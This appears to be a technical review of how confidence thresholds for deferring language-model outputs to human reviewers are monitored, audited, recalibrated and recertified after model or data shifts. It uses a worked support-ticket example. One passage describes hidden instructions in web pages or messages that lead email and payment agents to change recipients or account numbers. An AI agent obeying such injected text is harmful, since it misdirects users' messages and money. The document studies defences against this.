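$$\chi^2=\sum_k\frac{(O_k-E_k)^2}{E_k}.$$

Suppose a model normally sends equal numbers of tickets to four departments. In a window of 50 tickets, the expected count is 12.5 per department. If the actual counts are 30, 10, 6 and 4, the chi-squared statistic is 34.2. It would exceed 7.8 by chance in only 5% of windows. A detector that runs continuously has many opportunities to raise a false alarm, so Saeed and colleagues used simulations to set a stricter limit.

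The test caught 95% of the streams with changed label frequencies for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one, after about 36 cases on average. When only half of the new cases came from the changed environment, it still caught 80% and 86%, respectively. The detectors based on confidence or distance caught at most 1%, because each article resembled earlier ones and the model's confidence had not changed.

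Such a count would also have shown the change in the content-filter example, where removals fell from 50% to 18% of the filter's automatic decisions. Neither coverage nor the overall error rate showed this change.

These alarms don't show that a threshold has failed. In the news streams with changed label frequencies, the average error rate among accepted answers stayed within the 10% target. The test can also miss a serious failure if the model's new mistakes leave the label counts unchanged. It doesn't apply directly to free-text replies, which have no fixed labels.

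An alarm also doesn't show how far to move the threshold. Saeed and colleagues had their system switch to a more cautious threshold after an alarm. On the MMLU exam questions, the share of streams that exceeded the error target fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On the users' requests, the share rose from 20% to 38% for the smaller model.

### Measuring the size of a shift

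An operator might hope to ignore small changes and act only on large ones. Total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

If 50% of scores used to be low, 30% medium and 20% high, and the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%, the distance is (0.20 + 0 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.20.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to study agents that send emails and make payments. Hidden instructions in a web page or message can make such an agent change the recipient or the account. A detector scores each field for outside influence, and the software lets the field through if the score is low enough. The researchers allowed at most 2% of all recipient and account fields to be both corrupted and let through.

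They then added increasing amounts of noise to the detector's scores while keeping the threshold fixed. They report that the threshold exceeded its 2% budget once the total variation distance passed about 0.41, and suggest recalibrating as the measured distance approaches that value.

Their results give little support for using 0.41 as a warning level. The correlation between distance and the rate of corrupted fields let through was only 0.10. At each of the nine noise levels, the average rate was between 0.5% and 1.0%, well within the budget. The crossing therefore seems to come from particular runs, not the typical result.

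The theory doesn't single out 0.41 either. Rahman and colleagues show that the error rate after a shift is at most the original budget plus the distance:

$$\mathrm{Risk}_Q\le \alpha+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

With a budget of 2% and a distance of 0.41, the error rate could be as high as 43%. A distance of only 0.03 could raise the rate to 5% if the whole change consisted of corrupted fields that pass the threshold. A much larger distance could be harmless if attacks stopped and most fields became clean.

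The distance in this bound must also account for whether each field is corrupted, which requires labels. A distance computed from the scores alone can be zero even when errors double, as in the support example.

In the same study, a fixed threshold for recipient and account fields exceeded the 2% budget in 5 of 24 tests with tools the system had not seen during calibration. When the researchers removed the attacker's exact text, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.39, so it tended to rank corrupted fields as safer than clean ones. A fixed threshold shared by all types of field let through 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. Setting a new threshold for each type of field brought the rate back within budget, but only by blocking or changing 84% of legitimate fields.

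### Comparing accuracy before and after

With a few labels from the target, an operator can compare the model's accuracy there with its accuracy in the source. Afrin and Shihab tested whether a large gap between the two predicts that recalibration will transfer badly. They used thirteen models as judges on eight tasks, including maths, summaries and code. For each pair of tasks, they fitted a recalibration map on one and checked whether it improved or worsened the judge's Brier score on the other. The study covered 1,176 such transfers.

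In the 448 main transfers, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the worsening of the Brier score was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55). With answers from a second model, it fell to 0.09 (interval −0.11 to 0.34). Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no relationship.

Afrin and Shihab used separate sets of labels to measure the gap and to judge the outcome. Measuring the gap partly with the outcome labels would have given a correlation of 0.44, but chance variation in those labels would have affected both the gap and the outcome.

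Small samples may explain part of the weak result. The researchers measured accuracy with only 16 labels on each side of a transfer. Even if exactly half of the answers were correct on both tasks, the measured difference in accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. A gap measured with thousands of labels might be more informative, but it still couldn't show whether the errors had moved to the high-scoring answers.

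The same 16 target labels were more useful when the researchers used them to measure the judge's own error. The Brier score of the raw confidence scores helped predict the error after recalibration for answers from both models. An operator with a few target labels should therefore compare them with the confidence scores, not just count how many answers are right.

Afrin and Shihab also built a formal test for failed transfer. It uses the fact that calibration error is at least as large as the difference between accuracy and average score. If $\hat\pi_s$ and $\hat\pi_t$ are the measured accuracies in source and target, and $\hat\mu_s$ and $\hat\mu_t$ are the average recalibrated scores, the test computes a lower bound on the target's calibration error:

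$$L=|\hat\pi_t-\hat\pi_s|-|\hat\mu_t-\hat\mu_s|-|\hat\pi_s-\hat\mu_s|-4\epsilon_s-2\epsilon_t.$$

The last two terms allow for sampling error. If $L$ is above 0.10, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the calibration error also exceeds 0.10.

The allowance for sampling error makes the test very weak. With 16 labels on each side, the last two terms add up to 2.67. The accuracy gap cannot exceed 1, so the test cannot detect any failure. With 1,024 labels on each side, those two terms still add up to 0.33, and the remaining terms must come to more than 0.43 before the test rejects a map.

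On simulated populations built from the real data, the test detected none of the failures with up to 256 labels, 2% of them with 512 and 13% with 1,024. Its lower bounds were always correct, so an operator could trust a rejection, but a pass would be almost no reassurance.

### Labels from the review queue

The company's reviewers label tickets every day, but only deferred ones. Suppose the model gives a score above 0.9 to every ticket about the setting that moved, because it has answered that question so often. Its replies to those tickets are released, and reviewers never see them. Reviewers might find 160 wrong drafts among 400 deferred tickets both before and after the change, while errors among released replies double from 30 to 60.

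*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) discusses the general form of this problem, in which past decisions determine which cases have labels. Weighting methods can correct for uneven sampling only if every kind of case has some chance of being labeled. A deferral rule with no audits gives accepted cases no such chance, so the operator can only extrapolate to them from the review queue. The model's confidence can't replace the missing labels, because the operator needs to check whether that confidence is reliable on the accepted cases.

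### Auditing released answers

To audit the accepted cases, the company selects some released replies at random, whatever their score or topic, and has staff mark them. Complaints can't replace this sample, since customers may not notice an error or bother to report it.

Suppose the company promised a selective risk of at most 5%, and staff mark 100 released replies and find 10 wrong. The estimated selective risk is 10%, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, a two-sided version of the bound used for certified thresholds, runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. Because the interval just includes 5%, the company can't conclude from this audit that the threshold has failed. If staff mark 200 replies and find 20 wrong, the interval is 6.2% to 15.0%, and the company can conclude that the threshold has failed.

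The company releases 600 replies a day, and marking 200 of them in one day would take considerable work. At seven a day, marking 200 would take about a month. But if the error rate rose from 5% to 10% halfway through that month, the audit would estimate the average, about 7.5%, and could easily miss the failure.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, build random checks into the deferral rule. An expert reviews every case below the threshold and a random share of those above it. To estimate the total number of errors, they count each error found as one divided by the probability that its case would be reviewed. If the company audits each released reply with 5% probability, each error found counts as 20, so three errors in a day's audit give an estimate of about 60 wrong replies among the 600 released.

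Their method also uses these weighted errors to adjust the threshold. It limits the long-run share of the model's errors that escape review, which differs from selective risk, the share of released replies that are wrong. The company's reviewers catch 160 wrong drafts a day in the queue. If another 60 are sent without review, 27% of the model's errors escape, although only 10% of the released replies are wrong.

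Gibbs and colleagues assume that the auditor is always right. If the true error rate is 5% and the auditor wrongly marks 3% of the good replies as errors, the measured rate will be about 7.9%. With a large enough audit, the operator would then conclude that the threshold had failed when it had not.

Repeated audits create another source of false alarms. Suppose the true error rate is exactly at the 5% target and the company runs a separate audit every week, raising an alarm whenever the whole 95% interval is above the target. Each audit has up to a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one over 52 weeks could reach 73%. Sequential monitors use wider intervals that remain valid however often the operator checks them.

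Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of human labels such a monitor needs. A second model labels a large number of cases, and a small human sample corrects its bias. Say the second model marks 6% of 6,000 released replies as wrong. In a random audit of 100 of them, it marks 7 as wrong and staff mark 10. The combined estimate is

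$$6\%+(10\%-7\%)=9\%.$$

One test of the method used a small language model that answered questions, with one human label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. The model's average error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 280. The method's monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for a monitor that used only the human labels. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The method's monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800, while a monitor with no human labels never raised one. These monitors track the average error rate since the start, so a long period of good performance delays the alarm.

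Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves that if a system learns outcomes only for the answers it releases, no procedure that ever releases anything can guarantee its error rate under arbitrary shifts, because it has to release an answer that may be wrong to find out whether conditions have changed. In 16 transfers between datasets, static and adaptive conformal rules violated the error-rate target in 14 runs. A monitor that received labels for every case, including deferred ones, had no violations and released 65–97% of answers where the target was achievable. A company that checks all deferred replies and a random sample of released ones has labels from both sides of the threshold, though far fewer from the released side.

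The scores of the audited replies can help an operator identify the kind of failure. Of 200 randomly chosen replies, about 117 would score at least 0.95 and 83 would score between 0.90 and 0.95. If 3 of the 20 errors are in the higher group and 17 in the lower, the groups' error rates are 2.6% and 20%, and raising the threshold to 0.95 would probably solve the problem. After the menu change, the company would expect about 12 errors in the higher group and 8 in the lower, or roughly 10% in each. Raising the threshold would then send many more tickets to staff without making the released replies more accurate.

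## How is a threshold reset, and how many labels does it take?

An operator whose threshold has failed can either correct the confidence scores or move the threshold. Doing either reliably takes labelled cases from the target.

### Changing the scores or the threshold

If a recalibration map $g$ is strictly increasing, then

$$g(S)\ge\tau\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad S\ge g^{-1}(\tau),$$

so a threshold of $\tau$ on the new scores releases exactly the same answers as a threshold of $g^{-1}(\tau)$ on the old ones. Suppose that after a model update, answers with a score of 0.9 are right only 75% of the time. A map that takes the square root of the odds turns 0.9 (9 to 1) into 0.75 (3 to 1). Keeping the threshold at 0.9 on the new scores is then the same as raising it to 0.988 (81 to 1) on the old ones. The operator should make only one of these changes, because a threshold of 0.988 on the new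 scores would correspond to about 0.9998 on the old ones.

Moving the threshold and recalibrating both leave the answers in the same order, so neither fixes poor ranking. Recalibration is worth the extra work if the operator sets the threshold from costs, because that calculation requires calibrated probabilities. If the operator only needs to meet an error target or a review budget, moving the threshold is enough.

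The equivalence also limits how much money calibration can save. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) describes a small model that extracts camera details from photo searches and passes doubtful ones to a larger model. The system's confidence score is based on the average gap between the two most likely tokens at each step. After recalibrating the score and choosing a threshold, the system cost 31% less than using the larger model every time, with slightly lower accuracy. It also cost about 10% less than a rule based on token entropy at the same accuracy. Kotte credits calibration rather than threshold tuning, but recalibration never reverses the order of two scores, so a well-chosen threshold on the raw gap would have cost no more. The advantage over entropy more likely comes from the gap being a better score.

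### Three ways to fit a map

**Temperature scaling** fits one number, $T$. The operator converts each score to log-odds, divides by $T$ and converts back:

$$g_T(s)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(s)}{T}\right),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(s)=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

The operator then tries different values of $T$ on the labelled cases and keeps the one with the lowest average log loss. The loss for each case is $-\ln g_T(s)$ if the answer is right and $-\ln(1-g_T(s))$ if it is wrong. The square-root map above has $T=2$.

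Temperature scaling assumes that one factor corrects every score. It leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it. If answers with a score of 0.9 are right only 40% of the time, even a very large $T$ lowers the score only to about 0.5. Shen reached this limit with stated confidence, where the best temperature was the highest one the search allowed in eight of 22 combinations of model and task.

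**Platt scaling** adds a second number, which shifts all the log-odds up or down:

$$g_{a,b}(s)=\sigma\bigl(a\operatorname{logit}(s)+b\bigr).$$

Suppose answers scored 0.9 are right 60% of the time and answers scored 0.5 are right 20% of the time. Setting $a=0.82$ and $b=-1.39$ corrects both, which temperature scaling cannot do. For Gemma3-1B on school science questions, Shen reduced ECE from 0.687 to 0.262 with temperature scaling and to 0.030 with Platt scaling. Platt scaling assumes that the right correction is a straight line in log-odds, and it preserves ranking only if $a$ is positive.

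**Isotonic regression** assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. The operator sorts the labelled cases by score and gives each a value of 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Wherever a value is higher than the next one up, the operator replaces both with their average, and repeats this until the values never decrease. Take six answers:

| Score | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
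|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The example also shows two weaknesses. The highest score gets a probability of 1 based on a single label, and four different scores become tied, so the operator can no longer put a threshold between them. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases left only one. Shen therefore used Platt scaling for deferral, although the two methods reduced ECE by similar amounts.

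More flexible maps need more labels. Khan and Misri tested this in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) on Laya, a small model that chooses from a list of options. They grouped 1,065 synthetic questions by type and number of options, and fitted a separate map for each group. Temperature scaling came close to its best result with 10 labels per group. Platt scaling needed about 20 labels to do comparably well, and isotonic regression about 80. With 320 labels per group, Platt scaling had the lowest calibration error.

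Other studies broadly agree. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 labelled maths questions were enough for Platt scaling and isotonic regression to improve calibration substantially. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) used larger samples and found that the two methods gave similar results, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective. With 22,500 labels, Kotte reduced ECE from 0.12 to 0.03 using isotonic regression and to 0.08 using temperature scaling. Kotte also derives a bound on isotonic regression's calibration error that shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes eight times as many labels.

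Five labels can be too few even for temperature scaling. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, fitted a temperature for Llama-2-Chat 70B on five examples per task, and calibration got worse on some tasks. It improved on all seven tasks when they instead chose the temperature that brought the model's probabilities closest to those of its base model. This method avoids estimating accuracy from five answers, but it requires access to a well-calibrated base model.

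### Labels from the source or the target

Afrin and Shihab compared these maps in their 448 main transfers, which covered eight small judge models and eight tasks. They fitted each map with labels from the source task, the target task or several other tasks, then tested it on 24 further cases from the target. They counted a transfer as harmful if applying the map worsened the Brier score.

| Map | Labels used to fit it | Average change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
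|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 24 from the source | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | 24 from the source | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic | 24 from the source | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature | 168 from all seven tasks other than the target | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 from the target | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 from the target | −0.136 | 12% |

Afrin and Shihab emphasize that temperature scaling on target labels harmed 9% of transfers, while Platt scaling on source labels harmed 34%. That comparison changes both the method and the labels. With Platt scaling, switching from source to target labels cut harmful transfers from 34% to 12%. With temperature scaling, they fell only from 13% to 9%, and the 95% intervals overlap almost completely (2–26% and 0–24%). Pooling seven other tasks worked nearly as well on average as using target labels, but harmed nearly twice as many transfers.

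Platt scaling probably transfers badly because it learns how accurate the source answers were. In a fifth of the source fits, $a$ fell almost to zero, so the map gave nearly every answer the same probability, roughly the overall accuracy in the source. If 10% of answers are right in the source and 70% in the target, such a map still gives nearly every target answer a probability of about 10%. Temperature scaling can at most flatten the scores to 0.5.

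Much of its success may also come from flattening the scores. The best method in the table lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to about 0.243, but giving every answer a score of 0.5 would have achieved 0.25. Average AUROC stayed at 0.61, so even after recalibration the scores would have been of limited use for deferral.

Target labels mattered more for stronger judges, whose raw scores were already better. With four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, fitting Platt scaling on source labels made the Brier score worse in 55% of transfers, and by 0.018 on average. Fitting it on 16 target labels improved the score by 0.118. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, source labels worsened the Brier score by 0.052 and target labels improved it by the same amount.

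Afrin and Shihab also tried importance weighting to make the source labels more useful, but weighted and unweighted Platt scaling had the same average Brier score, 0.362. They estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell source questions from target questions by their wording, and it usually separated them perfectly. Because no source question looked like a target question, all the source questions counted almost equally after the researchers capped the largest weights.

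Weighting worked when the data met its assumptions. In a simulation with overlapping cases, it reduced the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as well as using the true weights. A correction for label shift also helped in simulations of pure label shift, but it made 49% of transfers worse on the real tasks.

### Better probabilities and worse decisions

A map can improve the average Brier score and still lead to worse decisions at a particular threshold. It might lower the scores of many wrong answers that had been near 1, while also moving some correct answers from 0.6 to 0.45. If the threshold is 0.5, the rule now defers those correct answers.

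Afrin and Shihab tested a rule that accepted any answer with a score of at least 0.5 and assigned a penalty of 0.5 to each deferral. With the raw scores, the rule accepted 74% of answers and the average penalty was 0.507. After Platt scaling fitted on the other seven tasks, it accepted 37% and the average penalty rose to 0.728. Both results were worse than deferring every case, which would have given an average penalty of 0.5.

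The researchers attribute the increase in average cost to scores that the map pushed below the threshold, but those scores can't explain all of it. Deferring an extra 37% of cases adds at most 0.185, and the increase was 0.221. The map may also have pushed some wrong answers above the threshold.

### Certifying a new threshold

Labels from the target also let an operator certify a new threshold directly, without fitting a map. The simplest case is a sample of accepted answers with no errors. If the true error rate were $\alpha$, the chance of seeing $n$ right answers in a row would be $(1-\alpha)^n$. An operator can therefore certify a risk of $\alpha$ with 95% confidence when

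$$(1-\alpha)^n\le 0.05.$$

This takes 29 accepted cases for a 10% error rate, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. If the sample contains errors, the Clopper-Pearson bound gives the number of cases needed:

| Errors found | To certify 10% | To certify 5% | To certify 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

Only answers above the threshold count towards these numbers. If the threshold accepts half of all cases, finding 59 accepted ones takes about 118 randomly chosen cases. An operator can save labels by sampling only from cases above the lowest threshold under consideration.

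Suppose the support-ticket company wants a selective risk of at most 10%. It labels 200 new tickets and finds that 150 replies score at least 0.9, of which 10 are wrong. The measured error rate is 6.7%, but the upper bound is 11.0%, so the company can't certify a threshold of 0.9. Of the 100 replies that score at least 0.95, 4 are wrong. The upper bound for these replies is 8.9%, so the company can certify a threshold of 0.95.

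The choice of bound can affect the number of labels needed as much as the data does. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* includes tests with the Hoeffding bound, which also works for answers that earn partial credit. It adds $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the measured error rate, where $n$ is the number of accepted cases and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of a false certificate. With no observed errors and $\delta=0.05$, certifying an error rate of at most 10% with this bound takes 185 accepted cases instead of 29.

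No number of labels can certify high coverage for an inaccurate model. If the model is wrong on a share $e$ of all cases and the target is $r^*$, even a perfect ranking must defer at least

$$\frac{e-r^*}{1-r^*}$$

of them. The same study's models got an average of 80% of one set of trivia questions wrong, so a rule with a 10% target would have to defer at least 78% of those questions. An operator can estimate $e$ from a small random sample before paying for a larger one.

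### Trying many thresholds

The company in the example tried two thresholds, so it had two chances to pass by luck. Suppose an operator tries 20 thresholds whose true error rates are all just above the target, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Real tests share many of the same cases, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

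The simplest correction divides the 5% among the candidates. With 20 candidates, each has to pass at 0.25%, which raises the minimum for a 10% target from 29 error-free cases to 57. Saeed and colleagues instead tested from strictest to loosest and stopped at the first failure, which requires no such division. But a very strict threshold may accept too few cases to pass, which would end the search immediately. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* therefore skips thresholds that accept fewer than 20 labelled cases. The operator has to fix this starting rule before looking at the labels.

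Picking the loosest threshold that looks safe can exceed the target error rate, even with some allowance for error. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) analysed a published rule of this kind in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. They constructed a case with 25 labels and a 20% target in which the exact error rate, averaged over all possible samples, is 20.8%. The excess is small, but it comes from the procedure, not an unlucky sample.

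A test can be made stricter with little loss of coverage. For Qwen3-4B, Salem and colleagues lowered the allowed chance of a false certificate from 5% to 2.5%. With no change in the mix of questions, the share of trials over the error target fell from 11.0% to 5.4%, and coverage fell from 84.9% to 83.0%.

### From 25 labels to 500

Salem and colleagues also measured how many new labels Llama-3.1-8B needed after the move from MMLU-Pro to the school science questions of ARC Challenge. The table shows coverage with a 10% error target.

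| New labels | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New labels only | 0% | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Old and new labels pooled | 28.8% | 32.7% | 33.7% | 35.8% | 38.6% | 41.7% |

Coverage is zero at 25 labels because, as calculated above, certifying 10% takes at least 29 accepted cases. With 50 labels, a threshold can pass only if it accepts at least 29 of them, or 58%. The average coverage of 27.7% therefore suggests that the rule found a usable threshold in fewer than half the trials and deferred everything in the rest. Most of the gain in coverage comes by 100 labels, and going from 250 to 500 adds only two percentage points.

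Pooling the old and new labels gave higher coverage than new labels alone with up to 50 new labels, but much lower coverage from 100 on. The old questions were harder, so their errors probably kept the threshold too strict. Reweighting the old labels to resemble the new questions raised coverage from 28.8% to about 38%, but 100 new labels alone did better than either method. A certificate based on pooled labels is not strictly valid for the new questions, because it applies to a mixture of the two datasets.

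### Separate thresholds for groups

A single threshold works poorly if the same confidence score corresponds to different accuracy on different kinds of case. For example, Khan and Misri found that Laya's average confidence was 22 points above its accuracy on questions with 12 options, but 5 points below on questions with three to five. These errors partly cancelled, so ECE over all the questions was only 0.073. Fitting one temperature to all the questions raised ECE to 0.173.

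With one cut-off for all groups and a 10% error target, Laya answered 6.9% of questions, and 13.0% of those answers were wrong. With a separate cut-off for each group, it answered 45.4%, with 10.3% wrong. Recalibrating each group and then using a single cut-off gave almost the same result, with 46.3% answered and 10.5% wrong. This is the equivalence from the start of the section applied to each group. Both methods change the ranking across groups, so an answer that scores 0.8 in one group can now take priority over one that scores 0.9 in another.

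These cut-offs were not certified, and both error rates are slightly above the target. The maps were also less reliable on unfamiliar data. Khan and Misri found that recalibrating by group reduced calibration error for 31 of 33 versions of the model when the test questions resembled those used for fitting, but for only 21 when the test questions came from a dataset excluded from fitting.

Salem and colleagues wanted a certificate for each level of difficulty, but group thresholds greatly reduced coverage in their experiments. An answer that failed its own group's threshold could still pass a more general one. The results below are for tests in which the mix of questions did not change.

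| | One threshold: coverage | Trials over the target | Group thresholds: coverage | Trials over the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 11.0% | 47.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 3.0% |

Each group needs enough labels of its own, and the 5% chance of error has to be split across all the certificates. Salem and colleagues split it across five thresholds, which raises the minimum for each from 29 error-free cases to 44. Without this correction, Qwen's coverage would have been 58.4%, so the correction accounts for about 11 of the 37 points lost. With 57 groups, one for each subject in the original MMLU exam questions, every group would need at least 67 accepted cases without an error, or 3,819 in total.

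The two studies reach different conclusions because their groups differ. The same Laya score corresponded to different accuracy in different groups, so separate thresholds corrected a real distortion. Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, so knowing the group added no information beyond the score. An operator who only needs to control the overall error rate should therefore use separate thresholds where audits show that the same score has different accuracy in different groups. Promising an error rate to each group of customers may also justify separate thresholds, despite the extra labels and lower coverage.

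### When the labels are wrong

Random labelling mistakes tend to make a threshold too strict. If the true error rate is $r$ and labellers flip a random share $\eta$ of the labels, the measured rate is

$$r(1-\eta)+(1-r)\eta=r+\eta(1-2r).$$

With a true rate of 5% and 5% of labels flipped, the measured rate is 9.5%. With 10% flipped, even perfect answers appear to have a 10% error rate, so a large sample can't certify a 10% target. Salem and colleagues flipped labels at random for Qwen3-4B and found the expected loss of coverage:

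| Labels flipped | Coverage | Selective risk | Trials over the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

They call this desirable because bad labels lead to more deferral instead of more errors, but that depends on the labeling mistakes being random. Most accepted answers are right, so random flips mostly turn right answers into apparent errors. Reviewers may instead tend to approve wrong answers that sound plausible. Suppose 40 of 400 accepted replies are wrong and reviewers notice only 20 of them. The measured error rate is 5% and the upper bound is 7.2%, so the company would certify a target of 8% although the true rate is about 10%. More labels from the same reviewers would make the company more confident in the wrong figure.

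Some cases have no single right label because competent reviewers disagree. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) compared temperatures fitted on one label per case with temperatures fitted on the full spread of human answers. Those fitted on the full spread were higher in all nine tests, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48, and the gap was consistently larger for language than for images. A company whose reviewers often disagree about refunds could fit a calibration map to one verdict per ticket and still have overconfident scores. Having several reviewers label some of the same tickets would show how large the problem is.

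## What should an oversight pipeline do when the model or the cases change?

After a change, the operator should treat the old threshold as unproven until labelled cases from the new setting show that it still works. The support-ticket company can do this without stopping its service. Suppose it now receives 10,000 tickets a day and has promised that at most 10% of the replies it releases will be wrong. At a threshold of 0.90, the current model handles 8,500 tickets and staff review the other 1,500. About 7% of the released replies are wrong. The vendor then announces a new version of the model and a date for retiring the old one.

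### Recording what the threshold depends on

The company can tell whether a threshold still applies only if it has recorded how it chose that threshold. The record should include everything the threshold depends on, such as the model version and the definition of a correct answer, as well as the error target and the number of errors staff found.

The company should suspend the threshold if it changes the weights, fine-tunes the model, rewrites the prompt, switches to another score, takes on a new group of customers or changes the labelling rule. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds to this list a change in the documents a model can search, a new review procedure and a shift in the failures that staff observe. It also argues that the company doesn't have to restart the whole evaluation after an update. The company can reuse its old tickets and marking rules, but staff have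 to mark the new model's replies.

A gradual change in customers may not match any event on this list, so the evidence also needs an expiry date. *R-BED* (2026) proposes that a system should lose its permission to operate in high-consequence uses when the evidence behind that permission expires.

### Running both versions on the same tickets

Before the switch, the company can have the new version draft replies that no customer sees. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring how often an update changes the outcome for a request, such as from "defer" to "release":

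$$D=\Pr\bigl[g_{\text{old}}(x)\neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\bigr].$$

Suppose the company runs both versions on 1,000 stored tickets with the threshold still at 0.90:

| | New version releases | New version defers |
|---|---|---|
| Old version releases | 830 | 20 |
| Old version defers | 90 | 60 |

The outcome changes for 110 tickets, so $D$ is 11%. Staff mark the new replies and find 36 errors among the 90 newly released ones and 64 among the 830 that both versions release. The new version's selective risk is therefore 100/920, or 10.9%. At this threshold, the company would release about 1,000 wrong replies a day instead of 600.

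If the model samples its replies at random, some outcomes will differ even between two runs of the same version. Running the old version twice gives a baseline for $D$. $D$ also does not measure changes in the replies themselves, as *RADE* warns. Among the 830 tickets that both versions release, the update might turn 22 right replies into wrong ones and 16 wrong replies into right ones without affecting $D$.

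The company could also require the new version to be more accurate before adopting it. Saeed and colleagues tested such a rule on fine-tuned models. They accepted an update only if it significantly improved accuracy on new cases and lowered accuracy on old ones by at most five percentage points. The rule rejected all six updates trained on more data of a familiar kind, which brought no benefit. With only 80 test cases, it also rejected all three updates that improved the larger model's accuracy on finance tweets by 2.5 to 7.5 points. An update can pass this kind of test and still make an old threshold too permissive, because the test does not measure confidence.

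### A stricter threshold in the meantime

If only the model has changed, the safest interim measure is to keep using the old version. The company can't do this once the vendor retires that version, and it doesn't help if the tickets have changed. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an AI agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes validation again. During the suspension, the company would have to review all 10,000 tickets a day.

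A stricter threshold is less disruptive. Saeed and colleagues certified one threshold on four familiar tasks and another on two tasks chosen to simulate change. They compared several ways of using the two thresholds in the nine new environments described earlier, with a 10% error target and the same learned uncertainty score.

| Threshold rule | Qwen3-0.6B: violations | Coverage | Qwen3-4B: violations | Coverage |
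|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from all six tasks | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 3 of 27 | 55.8% |
| Threshold from the familiar tasks | 4 of 27 | 35.4% | 6 of 27 | 61.2% |
| Stricter threshold for unfamiliar inputs only | 4 of 27 | 35.4% | 6 of 27 | 60.9% |
| Stricter threshold for every input | 3 of 27 | 35.0% | 2 of 27 | 52.0% |

Applying the stricter threshold to every input gave the fewest violations for both models, but it lowered the larger model's coverage by nine points. Applying it only to inputs that looked unfamiliar made almost no difference. One reason is that the threshold from the simulated change was often no stricter than the one for familiar inputs.

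This is modest support for the rule. The researchers noticed the pattern while analysing their results and say that it needs confirmation. The drop from four violations to three is weak evidence, so most of the support comes from the larger model. With a 5% target, the rule deferred nearly everything, leaving coverage of 0% and 1.4%.

The experiment also changed the cases while keeping the model fixed. After a model update, a higher threshold may be no stricter than the old one. In the RLHF example, training made the scores so extreme that 0.996 on the new scale accepted the same answers as 0.90 on the old one. The company therefore has to choose the interim threshold from the new version's scores. If it certifies 0.95 on its ordinary stored tickets and 0.98 on a set of difficult billing disputes, it would use 0.98 for every ticket until it has fresh labels.

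### Finding enough reviewers

At a threshold of 0.98, the new version handles 50% of tickets, so staff must review 5,000 a day instead of 1,500. If one person can review 100 tickets a day, the company needs 50 reviewers instead of 15. With no extra staff, the queue grows by 3,500 tickets a day and reaches 17,500 after five days.

When cases exceed reviewer capacity, customers wait longer, or reviewers hurry and miss more errors. *R-BED* treats this as a reason to escalate because "an unreviewed signal is not a monitored signal". The company should decide in advance who can approve overtime, slower replies or a temporary limit on new tickets.

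The pipeline can estimate the workload before switching by counting how many recent drafts score below the proposed threshold, which takes no labels. Even a small change in the threshold can greatly change how many cases are deferred. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested deferral rules on eye photographs screened for glaucoma. Some small adjustments to the threshold raised the deferral rate to 100%. One type of model produced uncertainty estimates so close together that a useful threshold would have needed four or five decimal places.

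### Resetting the threshold

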